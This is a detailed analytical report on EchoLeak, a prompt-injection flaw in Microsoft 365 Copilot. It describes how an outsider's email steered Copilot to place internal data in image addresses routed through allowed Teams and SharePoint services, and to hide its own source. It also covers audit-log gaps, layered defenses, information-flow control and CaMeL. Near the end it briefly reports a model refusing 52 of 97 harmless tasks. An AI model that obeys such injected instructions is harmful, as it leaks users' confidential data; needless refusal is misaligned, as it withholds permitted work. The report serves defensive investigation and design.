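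9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1

The 0.91 comes from the "unproven" rating, which in CVSS 3.1 means that no exploit code is available or that an exploit is theoretical. EchoLeak was not theoretical, since Aim had demonstrated it and Microsoft had confirmed the report. Microsoft's choice is defensible only if "available" means publicly available, and exploit code probably wasn't public when Microsoft prepared the advisory.

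Aim published its method the same day. CVEFeed's entry lists four collections of public exploit code that mention EchoLeak, one of which was created on 12 June, the day after publication. Microsoft had already repaired Copilot by then, so nobody could have tested the code on it. The list doesn't establish that working exploit code exists, because two of the four are general collections that mention hundreds of flaws, and CVEFeed gathers such links automatically without checking that the code works.

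Microsoft could have changed "unproven" after Aim's publication, but it left the entry in place when it revised the record in February 2026 to replace the weakness class. The advisories of August 2025 and May 2026 have the same three answers, so Microsoft may enter them by default for flaws it has already fixed. "Proof of concept" would have raised the score only slightly, to 8.4, and "functional" to 8.6. Few readers would have noticed either change, because the National Vulnerability Database leaves these three answers out of its copy of Microsoft's judgments. The word "unproven" is more likely to mislead than the score, because someone who doesn't know the definition could think nobody had shown the attack to work.

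"Publicly Disclosed: No" also depends on timing. It describes the situation before Microsoft's announcement and was out of date within hours. "Exploited: No" refers only to real attacks, so it can be true even if a demonstration succeeded.

"Exploitation Less Likely" is Microsoft's forecast for the weeks after it releases a fix. Such forecasts help companies that take days or weeks to install updates, because attackers can use that time to study the fix and work out how to exploit the flaw. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak for everyone before publishing anything, so there was little left to forecast. The May 2026 advisory has no entry for this forecast.

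The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), an automated forecast, shows the problem more clearly. It estimates the chance that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. OpenCVE's history lists EchoLeak at 0.1 percent in early July 2025. By 16 November 2026, GCVE showed 7.2 percent, higher than for about 94 percent of the flaws that EPSS covers. The score rose even though the flaw had long been repaired and the danger to Copilot's customers had not increased.

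CISA's assessment in the CVE record helps organizations decide how quickly to respond. CISA found no exploitation and judged that attackers could automate the attack. It first rated the technical impact "partial" and later raised it to "total", the higher of its two options. CISA published no reason for the change, and Microsoft's advisory had not become more detailed in the meantime.

FIRST's *User Guide* warns against treating the CVSS base score as a full assessment of risk, because risk also depends on threats and on each organization's exposure. Both scorers judged EchoLeak severe, but on 11 June 2025 it posed almost no remaining risk to customers.

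### Who receives the credit?

Security advisories usually name the people who found the flaw. This credit costs Microsoft no money and gives researchers a reason to report flaws privately instead of selling or publishing them. It also directs readers to the people who know the most about the flaw. Microsoft keeps separate acknowledgment lists for researchers who report problems in its online services and in AI safety.

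The CVE record for EchoLeak has no credit field. It also had no link to Aim's write-up until the CVE program added one on 4 August 2025, almost eight weeks after publication. Microsoft did thank Aim Labs for reporting the flaw responsibly, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

The acknowledgments in Microsoft's advisory appear to name a Microsoft researcher as well as Aim Labs. Positive Technologies credits "Es7Evam" and one other finder, presumably Aim Labs. In an advisory from May 2026, Microsoft links that online name to Estevam Arantes "with Microsoft." The evidence that Arantes was credited for EchoLeak is second-hand but consistent.

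Arantes's contribution is unknown. Arantes may have discovered some of the same problems independently, or the credit may relate to the further problems that, by Goldman's account, Microsoft found in May. Microsoft has credited Arantes beside an outside finder at least once more, in *CVE-2026-26164*, so the shared credit may instead reflect a regular role in examining reports about Copilot. An investigator would want to know which explanation is right, because independent discovery would mean that Microsoft's own testing could find flaws of this kind.

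### Why Microsoft published an advisory at all

Until 2024, Microsoft would probably not have issued a CVE for EchoLeak. Cloud companies generally disclosed flaws in their services only when customers had to do something, reasoning that customers with nothing to install needed no information. In June 2024 Lisa Olson, a program manager at the Microsoft Security Response Center, announced in *Toward greater transparency* that Microsoft would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act.

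The reason Olson gave was that sharing information about flaws after they are fixed lets Microsoft and its partners "learn and improve." That purpose is closer to a safety investigation's than to an ordinary advisory's, but Microsoft still fills in the same fields it uses to tell customers what to patch.

Olson also cited new CVE program rules, which say companies should publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Olson stressed the word "or", which means a sufficiently harmful flaw should receive a CVE even if the vendor can fix it alone. The word "should" makes the rule a recommendation, and the vendor judges what counts as significant.

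Microsoft set the threshold for publishing cloud flaws at "critical" but did not define the word in its announcement. Later advisories suggest that it means Microsoft's own severity rating. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53774* (2025) reproduces the advisory for the Copilot leak of August 2025, which has a CVSS score of 6.5, or "medium." Microsoft nevertheless rated the flaw critical and published it under the cloud policy. On this reading, Microsoft's own rating determined whether it disclosed EchoLeak, and the dispute over whether the CVSS score was 9.3 or 7.5 had no bearing on the decision.

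Microsoft made no such promise for cloud flaws below critical. It has to tell customers about any that require them to act, but it can repair the rest without a public record, though the policy doesn't prevent it from publishing one. The next rating down, "important", is by far the most common for Microsoft's other products. Of the 72 flaws on STAR Labs' list for June 2025, 56 have that rating. The number of comparable flaws that Microsoft repairs in its cloud services without an announcement is unknown. An outside researcher can still publish a finding, as Aim did, but there may be no public record of a flaw that Microsoft's own staff find and rate as important.

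The policy still appears to be in force. Microsoft's Copilot advisory of May 2026 cites the 2024 announcement and repeats word for word the explanation Microsoft gave for EchoLeak. Microsoft was still issuing CVEs for Copilot on 17 September 2026, when it published the last three in stack.watch's list of Copilot flaws. The list doesn't indicate which CVEs required customers to act.

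## What would a safety investigation ask, and what evidence would it need?

An investigator would start from the same flaw as Microsoft's advisory, but would ask why the safeguards failed, why Microsoft had built them that way, and whether anyone had used the attack before the fix. Civil aviation has long had a procedure for answering such questions, and researchers have begun to propose similar procedures for AI.

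### The rules for air accident reports

Governments investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The annex's tenth edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), makes preventing accidents and incidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability.

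The ban on blame exists because investigators need people to talk about their own mistakes, and people may stop doing so if their statements later appear in a disciplinary hearing or a trial. Governments must reserve interview statements and cockpit voice recordings for accident investigation, unless their justice authorities decide that disclosure matters more. Investigators also may not publish the names of the people involved. In an EchoLeak investigation, these rules would protect a Microsoft engineer who explained why the link filter missed one form of Markdown.

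The final report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The analysis may use only facts documented in the first part, so readers can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. Investigators must note any relevant facts they could not obtain. Their conclusions should cover the immediate causes and "the deeper systemic causes."

The current edition, from July 2024, keeps this structure, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). Investigators should publish within twelve months if possible. They first send a draft to the other countries taking part, and they append any comments they don't accept. The country where the manufacturer designed or built the aircraft can take part and bring advisers from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer contributes expertise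 without controlling the findings. Microsoft, by contrast, wrote the only official account of EchoLeak.

A safety investigation can take place even if nobody was hurt. ICAO defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and says it differs from an accident "only in the result." Governments must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kilograms.

### How investigators decide what contributed

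Annex 13 leaves the method of analysis largely to the investigators. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes its method in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). The ATSB sorts possible factors into five levels, which the table applies to EchoLeak.

| Level | Example from transport | Question about EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence events | An engine fails | What did Copilot retrieve and write, and which servers sent the data out? |
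| Individual actions | A train driver does not detect a red signal | What did the user ask? |
| Local conditions | Fatigue, high workload | What else was in the context with the email? |
| Risk controls | Training, procedures, warning systems | Why did the classifier, link filter and allowlist not stop the attack? |
| Organizational influences | How a company identifies hazards | How did Microsoft review the design and test its repairs? |

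Investigators start with the events and work toward the organization. The ATSB considers the last two of the five levels the most important, because changes there can improve safety the most. It treats problems at the first three as signs of deeper problems. In EchoLeak, there is little to record at the second level, because the user only asked an ordinary question.

Critics have objected that a model like this steers investigators toward blaming organizations. The ATSB accepts that the model encourages them to look at organizations, but requires them to show that each suspected factor existed and had an influence before they report it.

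The test for influence comes from the definition of a contributing factor in the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*. A factor contributed if, without it, the event would probably not have happened, the harm would probably have been absent or less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least 66 percent, which investigators usually have to judge rather than calculate.

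The last part of the definition lets investigators work backward one link at a time. Suppose Microsoft had never tested its link filter on the less common form of Markdown (whether it did is unknown). Investigators might judge that a test would probably have removed the gap in the filter, that without the gap the image would probably not have appeared in Copilot's answer, and that without the image the data would probably have stayed inside the company. If each judgment only just reaches 66 percent and the attacker has no other route, the chance that the test would have prevented the leak is:

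0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.29

The missing test would count as a contributing factor even though it would probably not have prevented the leak. A civil court, which generally asks whether something is more likely than not, might reach a different conclusion. The ATSB accepts this difference because examining each link separately helps it find more fixable problems, and because a finding of contribution carries no liability.

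If the evidence is too weak to show that a factor had an influence, investigators can still report it as an "other factor that increased risk." Many statements about Microsoft's internal decisions would have to go in this category unless the company gave investigators access to its records.

The test is harder to apply to attacks than to accidents because a blocked attacker can look for another route, as Aim's researchers did each time a safeguard stopped them. Without the Teams service, they would still have had the SharePoint version, which required the victim to accept an invitation. The Teams service therefore made the attack more serious, which is enough under the definition, but it is harder to say that the attack would not have happened without it.

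Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a different method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). It treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole system, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Investigators map who or what was supposed to keep each part within safe limits, and what information they received back. They then ask why each decision made sense to the people who made it. CAST suits EchoLeak because the allowlist and the Teams service both worked as intended and were dangerous only in combination. A CAST investigator would ask whether the people who maintained Copilot's allowlist knew that an allowed Teams service would contact any outside address it received. The answer is unknown, and finding it would require interviews at Microsoft.

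### Proposals for AI agents

Transport investigators have no standard questions about what a language model read or why it followed an instruction. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a framework for such questions and used EchoLeak as their case study. They sort causes into three types:

- System factors are the same every time someone uses the agent. They include its training, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information to and from the model.
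- Contextual factors vary with the situation, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent reads.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice or understand something, to choose well, or to carry out an action correctly. The authors use the term for observable behavior and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

For EchoLeak, the system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding caught neither the malicious email nor the harmful answer. The contextual factor was that an attacker could send an email to an inbox that Copilot could read. The authors don't determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the email's commands for the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might help with the first error but would do less for the second, so the fix could depend on which one occurred.

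Ezell and colleagues would want logs of the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and the model's reasoning traces, which are the text some models write while working out an answer. They also ask for documentation of Copilot's defenses and a record of how Microsoft changed them. The reasoning traces may never have existed. Ravia names the model as GPT-4, which did not routinely write out its reasoning before answering. Ezell and colleagues also warn that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its output.

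Their list for EchoLeak is also incomplete. It covers Copilot's inputs and outputs, but the data left the company through the user's browser and a Teams server. Neither was a tool that Copilot had called, so even complete logs of Copilot's activity might not show whether the data reached the attacker.

The framework separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it. Reports could contain redacted logs, while the company would keep the full logs for a limited time, or longer if an investigation began. The framework gives the example of Anthropic, which by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days. Under a similar limit, a company investigating EchoLeak in May would have lost its logs from January unless someone had saved them.

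Work from 2026 focuses more on evidence that disappears. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an agent incident as a trajectory, the series of steps that led to it, and collecting message histories, execution logs and records of where outside data came from. It warns that manipulated context may exist only briefly. In the earlier example, the attacker's email would stay in Dana's inbox and the Norwood memo in its folder, but the context that combined them might exist only while Copilot answered her question.

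Public collections of AI incidents rarely contain this kind of detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four of them and finds that only the AI Incident Database has any fields for recording how an agent went wrong, and those are optional. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

### The evidence for EchoLeak

An investigation of EchoLeak would need at least the evidence below. Microsoft has not published a list of its records, so the third column is inferred. Some of these records may never have existed, and Microsoft may no longer have others.

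| Evidence | What it could show | Likely holder | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim's email, test results and report to Microsoft | Exactly what worked, and how often | Cato Networks, Microsoft | Partly, in Ravia's write-up |
| Retrieval and answer logs | What entered the context and what the model wrote | Microsoft; customers have audit records | No |
| Outgoing request logs | Which outside addresses Teams and SharePoint contacted | Microsoft | No |
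| Classifier tests | Which attacks Microsoft had tried, and how the classifier rated Aim's email | Microsoft | No |
| Design reviews | Whether anyone had considered the danger of outsiders' emails | Microsoft | No |
| Repair history | What the April fix changed and what Microsoft found in May | Microsoft | Only Gruss's brief account |
| The version of Copilot from before the fix | Whether investigators can repeat the attack | Microsoft | No |

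The last item corresponds to an aircraft's wreckage. Under Annex 13, governments must protect wreckage and other evidence for as long as the investigation needs them. Microsoft could not repair Copilot without changing the system an investigator would want to examine. The repair was right for customers, but only Microsoft could have kept a working copy of the old version. Ezell and colleagues point out that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and surrounding software.

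Customers have some evidence in Copilot's audit log. According to Microsoft's documentation as of early 2026, the log records who used Copilot, when and in which application, and which files and emails Copilot accessed. It also has a field for whether the injection classifier detected an attack in each file or email. The documented fields identify the question and the answer by number but don't include their text. An investigator could therefore learn that Copilot had read a stranger's email, but would have to look elsewhere for the web address Copilot wrote. It is unknown which of these fields existed in January 2025.

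The classifier field would be of little help in finding successful attacks. Aim's email got past the classifier, so its record would presumably show no detection, and a search for flagged messages would miss it.

### The gap in the audit log

In July 2025, while testing a product that relied on Copilot's audit log, Zack Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer without the log showing that it had accessed the file. Korman described the problem in August in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, on the website of Pistachio, a company that sells security training. Korman wrote that the gap could occur by chance and that a dishonest employee could also cause it on purpose.

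Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also describes the gap, though its account starts from Korman's article and so isn't fully independent. It places the problem in the details of audit events for SharePoint files, while Korman calls the log "empty." The difference would matter to an investigator because, unlike an empty log, an event without the file's name still shows that someone used Copilot at a certain time.

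The gap may have affected evidence about EchoLeak. According to an update to Korman's article, Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found the same problem and reported it to Microsoft a year earlier. If so, the gap probably existed throughout the known period of risk from EchoLeak, January to May 2025 (inferred). Whether a file appeared in the log could depend on how Copilot presented its answer, and Aim's email told Copilot not to mention its source. That instruction hid the email from Dana and might also have hidden it from the audit log. The published accounts don't establish whether it did, because they concern files rather than emails. Audit records from Aim's own tests, if Aim kept them, could probably show whether the email was logged.

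Microsoft told Korman that it would complete a fix on 17 August, but it did not issue a CVE. Its security response center first explained that CVEs were for flaws that required customers to act. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's 2024 policy. Microsoft then gave a different reason, that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers.

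Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy but considers the policy wrong, because the CVE rules also call for publication when someone besides the vendor needs to assess the risk. This objection is persuasive because a hospital that uses the log to check who has read patients' records would need to know that past entries might be missing, and fixing Copilot would not by itself restore them. Microsoft's explanations are public only through Korman's account, which quotes some of the company's messages. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6238* lists the article under a separate incident, so the flaw has a public entry there despite having no CVE.

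### Was any customer affected?

EchoLeak is not known to have harmed any customer. Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected, and Ravia presents this as confirmation. The statement could mean that Microsoft searched its logs for attacks and found none, or only that no customer had reported a theft and no alarm had gone off.

The best evidence would probably be the logs of outgoing requests. The Teams service, not the model, would have produced any record of the request to the attacker's server, so the email's instructions could not have kept it out of the logs. Microsoft could have searched these logs for unfamiliar servers and suspiciously long addresses. Separating the suspicious requests from the many ordinary ones would be easier if the logs also showed which requests came from a Copilot page.

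Even a complete search of the Teams logs would not cover every version of the attack. The SharePoint version would need a separate search. In the version with a link, the employee's browser contacted the attacker directly, so the evidence would be on the employee's computer or in the company's network logs, which Microsoft might not be able to see.

Microsoft or its customers could also have searched mailboxes for the malicious email, since the attack didn't depend on deleting it. A search for Aim's wording would find copies of Aim's message but could miss an attacker who wrote something different. A better search would look for long emails from outsiders that repeat the same instructions under many headings, although it would miss an attacker who sent several short messages.

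Customers can also check only as far back as their audit logs go. Microsoft's documentation gives a retention period of 180 days for audit logs of other companies' AI applications, but none for Copilot's. If Copilot's logs were kept equally long, a customer who read the advisory on 11 June 2025 could have looked back only to mid-December 2024. The flaws may be older than that, and the customer would have lost another day of records for each day they waited.

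A draft investigation could therefore make these findings:

- **Established:** Microsoft has stated that no customers were affected, and no victim is publicly known.
- **Inferred:** Widespread use of the attack before the fix is unlikely. An attacker would have had to discover a similar combination of unpublished flaws, which took Aim's specialists about three months. This argument is weaker for a government spy agency, which could afford the work and would have every reason to keep quiet about it.
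- **Unknown:** Whether anyone carried out a small number of successful attacks, and whether Microsoft searched any logs that could have revealed them.

Microsoft could narrow the last point considerably without disclosing any customer's data, by stating which logs it searched and how far back they went.

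## Which design decisions would the report name as contributing factors?

Aim's write-up shows how each safeguard in Copilot behaved under attack, so an investigator could learn a good deal about the design without Microsoft's records. The draft findings below cover six decisions, where a "decision" is anything Microsoft could have built differently, whether or not anyone at the company discussed it. Microsoft's reasons are not public, so the benefits in the table are inferred.

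The verdicts use the ATSB's two categories, "contributing factor" and "other factor that increased risk." Aim's researchers in effect tested two of the decisions, because they tried a link before an image and SharePoint before Teams. Their earlier attempts are direct evidence of how the attack worked without its later improvements.

| Decision | Likely benefit | Draft verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Put outside email and internal data in one context | Copilot can answer questions that involve both | Contributing factor (inferred) |
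| Rely on a classifier as the first barrier | Copilot can still use ordinary email | Other factor that increased risk (inferred) |
| Filter links by recognizing their written form | The filter is simple, and answers keep useful links | Contributing factor in the link version (established); role in the image versions unknown |
| Load images automatically | Icons and pictures appear at once | Contributing factor (established) |
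| Allow whole domains, including services that fetch outside addresses | The page keeps working when Microsoft adds or renames servers | Contributing factor (established); whether Microsoft checked for such services is unknown |
| Let retrieved text influence which sources are shown | Source lists stay short and relevant | Other factor that increased risk (inferred) |

### Outside email and internal data in one context

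Dana might ask Copilot whether a timber supplier's new offer fits her department's budget. The offer is in an outsider's email and the budget is in an internal file, so Copilot has to read them together to answer. Much office work is like this, which is a good reason to let an assistant combine outside and internal content.

Combining the attacker's email with internal material also made the leak possible. If the model had read only the email and Dana's question, there would have been little worth stealing. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest sorting retrieved material by how much the company trusts it and answering from one group at a time, with outside material included only when the user asks for it.

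Nobody has tested this on Copilot, so the verdict is inferred. Reddy and Gujral's paper is also inconsistent. In their table of defenses, which they call theoretical, they mark both this measure and the separation of trusted from untrusted text as failing to stop a zero-click leak, but elsewhere they write that the separation could have blocked EchoLeak.

A useful finding would be that nothing effectively limited what outside text could do once it was in the context. A finding against all mixing of outside text with internal data would be too broad to help designers, since that mixing is much of what customers pay for. Ravia considers the "core red flag" to be that the email referred to information beyond itself. A supplier's offer doesn't need to do that. It is unknown whether Microsoft had considered such a limit.

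### The classifier as the first barrier

Removing the classifier would have made the attack easier, so having one did not contribute to the leak. An investigator would instead ask whether a stricter classifier would have prevented it.

Stricter classifiers flag more legitimate emails by mistake. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, a 2025 paper on another defense, explains that detectors need an extremely low rate of false alarms to be useful and that many don't perform well enough. If a company receives 50,000 legitimate emails a day, a classifier that wrongly flags one percent of them would hide 500 from Copilot, and employees would soon complain that the assistant misses things. A classifier strict enough to catch Aim's wording would probably have had this problem.

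If a better classifier had caught Aim's email, the researchers might just have reworded it. It is therefore hard to say, with the 66 percent confidence the ATSB requires, that a better classifier would have prevented the leak, so the draft lists reliance on the classifier as a factor that increased risk rather than a contributing factor.

### Filtering links by their written form

Aim's trials of both written forms are direct evidence that the gap in Copilot's filter made the link version possible.

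A filter could have avoided the gap by checking addresses after the Copilot page had worked out where each link or image pointed. The page has to do this before it can display them, and a check at that stage would not depend on how the model had written the addresses.

The effect on the final version is less clear. Its image pointed to a Teams address, which belongs to Microsoft. Ravia writes that the filter was supposed to leave only safe targets, such as internal pages, but doesn't say whether a Teams address counted as safe. If it did, even a filter that recognized every written form would have let the image through.

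Reddy and Gujral say, without citing a source, that Microsoft has since begun removing alternative-form links and embedded images from outside text. That would stop an attacker from supplying a ready-made link, but it might not stop one who describes the link in words and has the model write it.

### Automatic images and whole domains

The allowlist that Ravia reproduces includes servers for connector icons and LinkedIn's media. Microsoft probably wanted small pictures to appear in answers automatically. Without automatic loading, the attacker would have needed the user to click, as in Aim's first working version. The attack would then have been less serious, which is enough for automatic loading to meet the ATSB's definition of a contributing factor.

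The allowlist was useful, but entries that covered every address under sharepoint.com, teams.microsoft.com and bing.com weakened it. Closing the Teams service alone would have left the SharePoint route open. Ravia describes no third route, though one may have existed. SC Media reports that in 2026 researchers at the security company Varonis got past Copilot's content security policy through a server-side fetch by Bing. It is unknown whether that route would have worked in January 2025.

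The draft finding therefore concerns the practice of allowing domains that contain such services, of which the Teams service is one example. Reddy and Gujral recommend listing only the addresses a page needs, rather than whole domains. Someone would still have to check what each service on the shorter list does with an address it receives.

### Letting retrieved text influence the sources shown

Aim hid its email from the list of sources, which shows that retrieved text could affect which sources the user saw. The leak didn't depend on this, so the decision to allow it doesn't meet the test for a contributing factor. It did increase risk, because a victim who saw an unfamiliar sender listed under an answer about leave might have reported it, and Microsoft might have learned of an attack sooner.

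Copilot could instead have listed everything it retrieved, using the retrieval system's record. Dana would then have seen the outsider's email regardless of what the model wrote, but the lists would have been longer and included some irrelevant entries.

### Changing one decision at a time

The table shows how each change would affect the three versions of the attack. The entries for automatic images and the Teams service are based on Aim's trials, and the others are inferred.

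| Change | Link version | SharePoint version | Teams version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches Aim's wording | Blocked until reworded | Blocked until reworded | Blocked until reworded |
| Filter catches every written form | Blocked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Images don't load automatically | Works with a click, as before | Needs a click | Needs a click |
| Teams service closed | Works | Works | Blocked |
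| No allowed domain fetches outside addresses | Works | Blocked | Blocked |
| All retrieved sources shown | Works, but easier to notice | Works, but easier to notice | Works, but easier to notice |
| Outside text can't steer the use of internal data | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looks for "cut sets", groups of controls that together close every route to a harmful outcome. This table contains two. The first is the change in the last row, which closes all three routes by itself because the model would never put the secret into an address. The second combines a complete link filter with an allowlist that excludes fetching services. Both controls are needed, because the link version would work again without the filter and the image versions might work again without the stricter allowlist.

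To close every exit, someone must first find them all. The table covers only the exits that Aim described, whereas a limit on outside text would also protect against exits nobody has found yet.

### Why four barriers can be weaker than they look

Microsoft describes Copilot's security as layered, so that if one control fails, others remain. Its July 2025 article on prompt injection, published a month after the advisory, groups the defenses into three stages: preventing the injection, detecting it and preventing its impact. Microsoft compares the last stage to the protections that keep a memory error in ordinary software from becoming a working attack. The article gives no success rates and doesn't mention EchoLeak. In EchoLeak, the link filter and the allowlist, both part of the last stage, failed to stop data from leaving.

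An invented calculation shows why layers are attractive. Suppose an attack must pass four barriers, each of which stops 90 percent of attempts, and that the barriers fail independently of one another. The chance that an attempt passes all four is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

This assumes that the attacker sends finished emails without knowing what stopped the earlier ones. An attacker who can test each barrier separately needs about ten tries on average to find something that passes it. Four barriers then take about 40 tries instead of 10,000, and the attacker can reuse whatever worked. An attacker could presumably have tested Copilot this way by buying a license, sending emails to their own mailbox and studying the answers.

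Independence is doubtful too. Once the model follows the attacker's instructions, the attacker can influence how it writes the link, where the link points and which sources it names. Suppose that getting past the classifier reduces the other three barriers from 90 percent effective to 50 percent. The chance becomes:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1 in 80

Matsuoka warns that the risks to different victims are also linked, because every organization that runs the same agent has the same weakness. Copilot's customers shared one service, so an email that worked against one company would probably have worked against others.

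### How defenses hold when attackers adapt

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes two studies that used adaptive attacks to test published defenses. In one, the attacks beat all eight defenses against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. In the other, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), success rates exceeded 90 percent against twelve defenses. That study also found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, although detectors still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

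Attackers in such studies can have advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to a model's internal calculations or a detector's verdicts. Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's classifier from outside, so attackers do not always need these advantages.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds based on the defender's answers. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only setup that did not fail used ordinary program code to check the finished answer, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

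That result supports checking answers outside the model, but it doesn't transfer directly to Copilot. The attacker sought specific secrets that the researchers had planted, whereas nobody can list in advance every sentence a company would want to keep private. Copilot's link filter also examined finished answers, and it failed because its rule was incomplete.

### Marking untrusted text

The least disruptive alternative is to mark outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Microsoft's Spotlighting can insert a character between words, surround the outside text with random markers, or encode all of it in a form the model can decode. Microsoft says the three methods differ in how easy they are to use, how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the model's work, but its article gives no figures.

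*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier tests Spotlighting was substantially less secure than CaMeL, a design discussed below. Marking is also only a probabilistic defense, and it would not have limited what an attacker could do once an attack succeeded.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control puts the limit outside the model, in ordinary program code that labels every piece of data and checks the labels before any data leaves the system. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it.

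Suppose that only Dana and Omar, the finance director, may read the Norwood memo. The outsider's email has two readers, its sender and Dana. Anything that draws on both has this set of permitted readers:

{Dana, Omar} ∩ {Dana, outsider} = {Dana}

A request that carries the result to the outsider's server would break the rule, so the program blocks it. The attacker's wording makes no difference, because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

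In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a system of this kind that they built at Microsoft. FIDES can also keep untrusted text away from the main model by storing it under a placeholder and sending it to a second, "quarantined" model that has no access to tools such as email.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of attacks hidden in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES without its label checks, and none against FIDES with them. None succeeded against a basic agent with the same checks either, so the checks provided the security. The rest of FIDES lets the agent finish more of its work, as the table shows for tasks without an attack.

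| Tasks completed (percent) | Unprotected agent | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The unprotected agent completed 84 percent of tasks, averaged equally over the four settings, while FIDES completed 50 percent. Few companies would accept that loss in an everyday assistant. Some of the loss was intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks forbid. Some came from GPT-4o's mistakes with the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o.

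Another drawback is "label creep", in which labels spread to results that don't depend on the untrusted data. If Dana's conversation includes one outside email, a cautious system may treat everything after it as untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) tests a way to estimate which inputs influenced a result, so that the system can drop the labels from the rest. Under a policy like that of FIDES, none of 34 attacking actions got through. But the method kept the necessary labels in almost all attack cases, not every one, so a designer who uses it gives up part of the guarantee.

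FIDES would not automatically have stopped EchoLeak, because it checks an agent's use of tools and the data left through an address in the displayed answer. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article, suggests treating displayed links as public channels if they lead to hosts not on an allowlist. Copilot's allowlist included the Teams service, so a policy that reused that list would have treated the EchoLeak image as safe (inferred). Even this design therefore needs an accurate account of where data can leave.

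Costa and colleagues published FIDES in May 2025, four months after Aim's report, so an investigator could not fairly criticize Microsoft for leaving it out of Copilot in January. The idea of keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions was older, and Costa and colleagues credit it to Willison.

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers must turn it on and that it treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted. A forgotten label could therefore create a gap, much as an unchecked allowlist entry did. Microsoft has also built a prototype for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. It is unknown whether Microsoft 365 Copilot uses information-flow control.

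### Planning before reading

CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, separates the two jobs more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material when the program calls for it, but can't add steps. For Dana's question about leave, the program might search for relevant documents, have the quarantined model answer from them, and display the answer. It wouldn't use the Norwood memo, because her question didn't call for it.

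Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where several agents work together, using five models and 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent used it separately. The remaining successes occurred when one agent passed untrusted text to another as though it were a user's instruction. An extended version that kept untrusted text separate from user instructions reduced the rate to zero.

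The average combines very different results for different models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 but only 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that newer models need less protection, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to work on GPT-5.5, and adaptive attackers have defeated every leading model included in larger tests.

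CaMeL's main drawback is that it fixes the plan in advance, so an agent can't add a step if it discovers halfway through a task that it needs one. The loss was smaller for the strongest models, though Claude Fable 5 complicated the measurement by refusing 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test.

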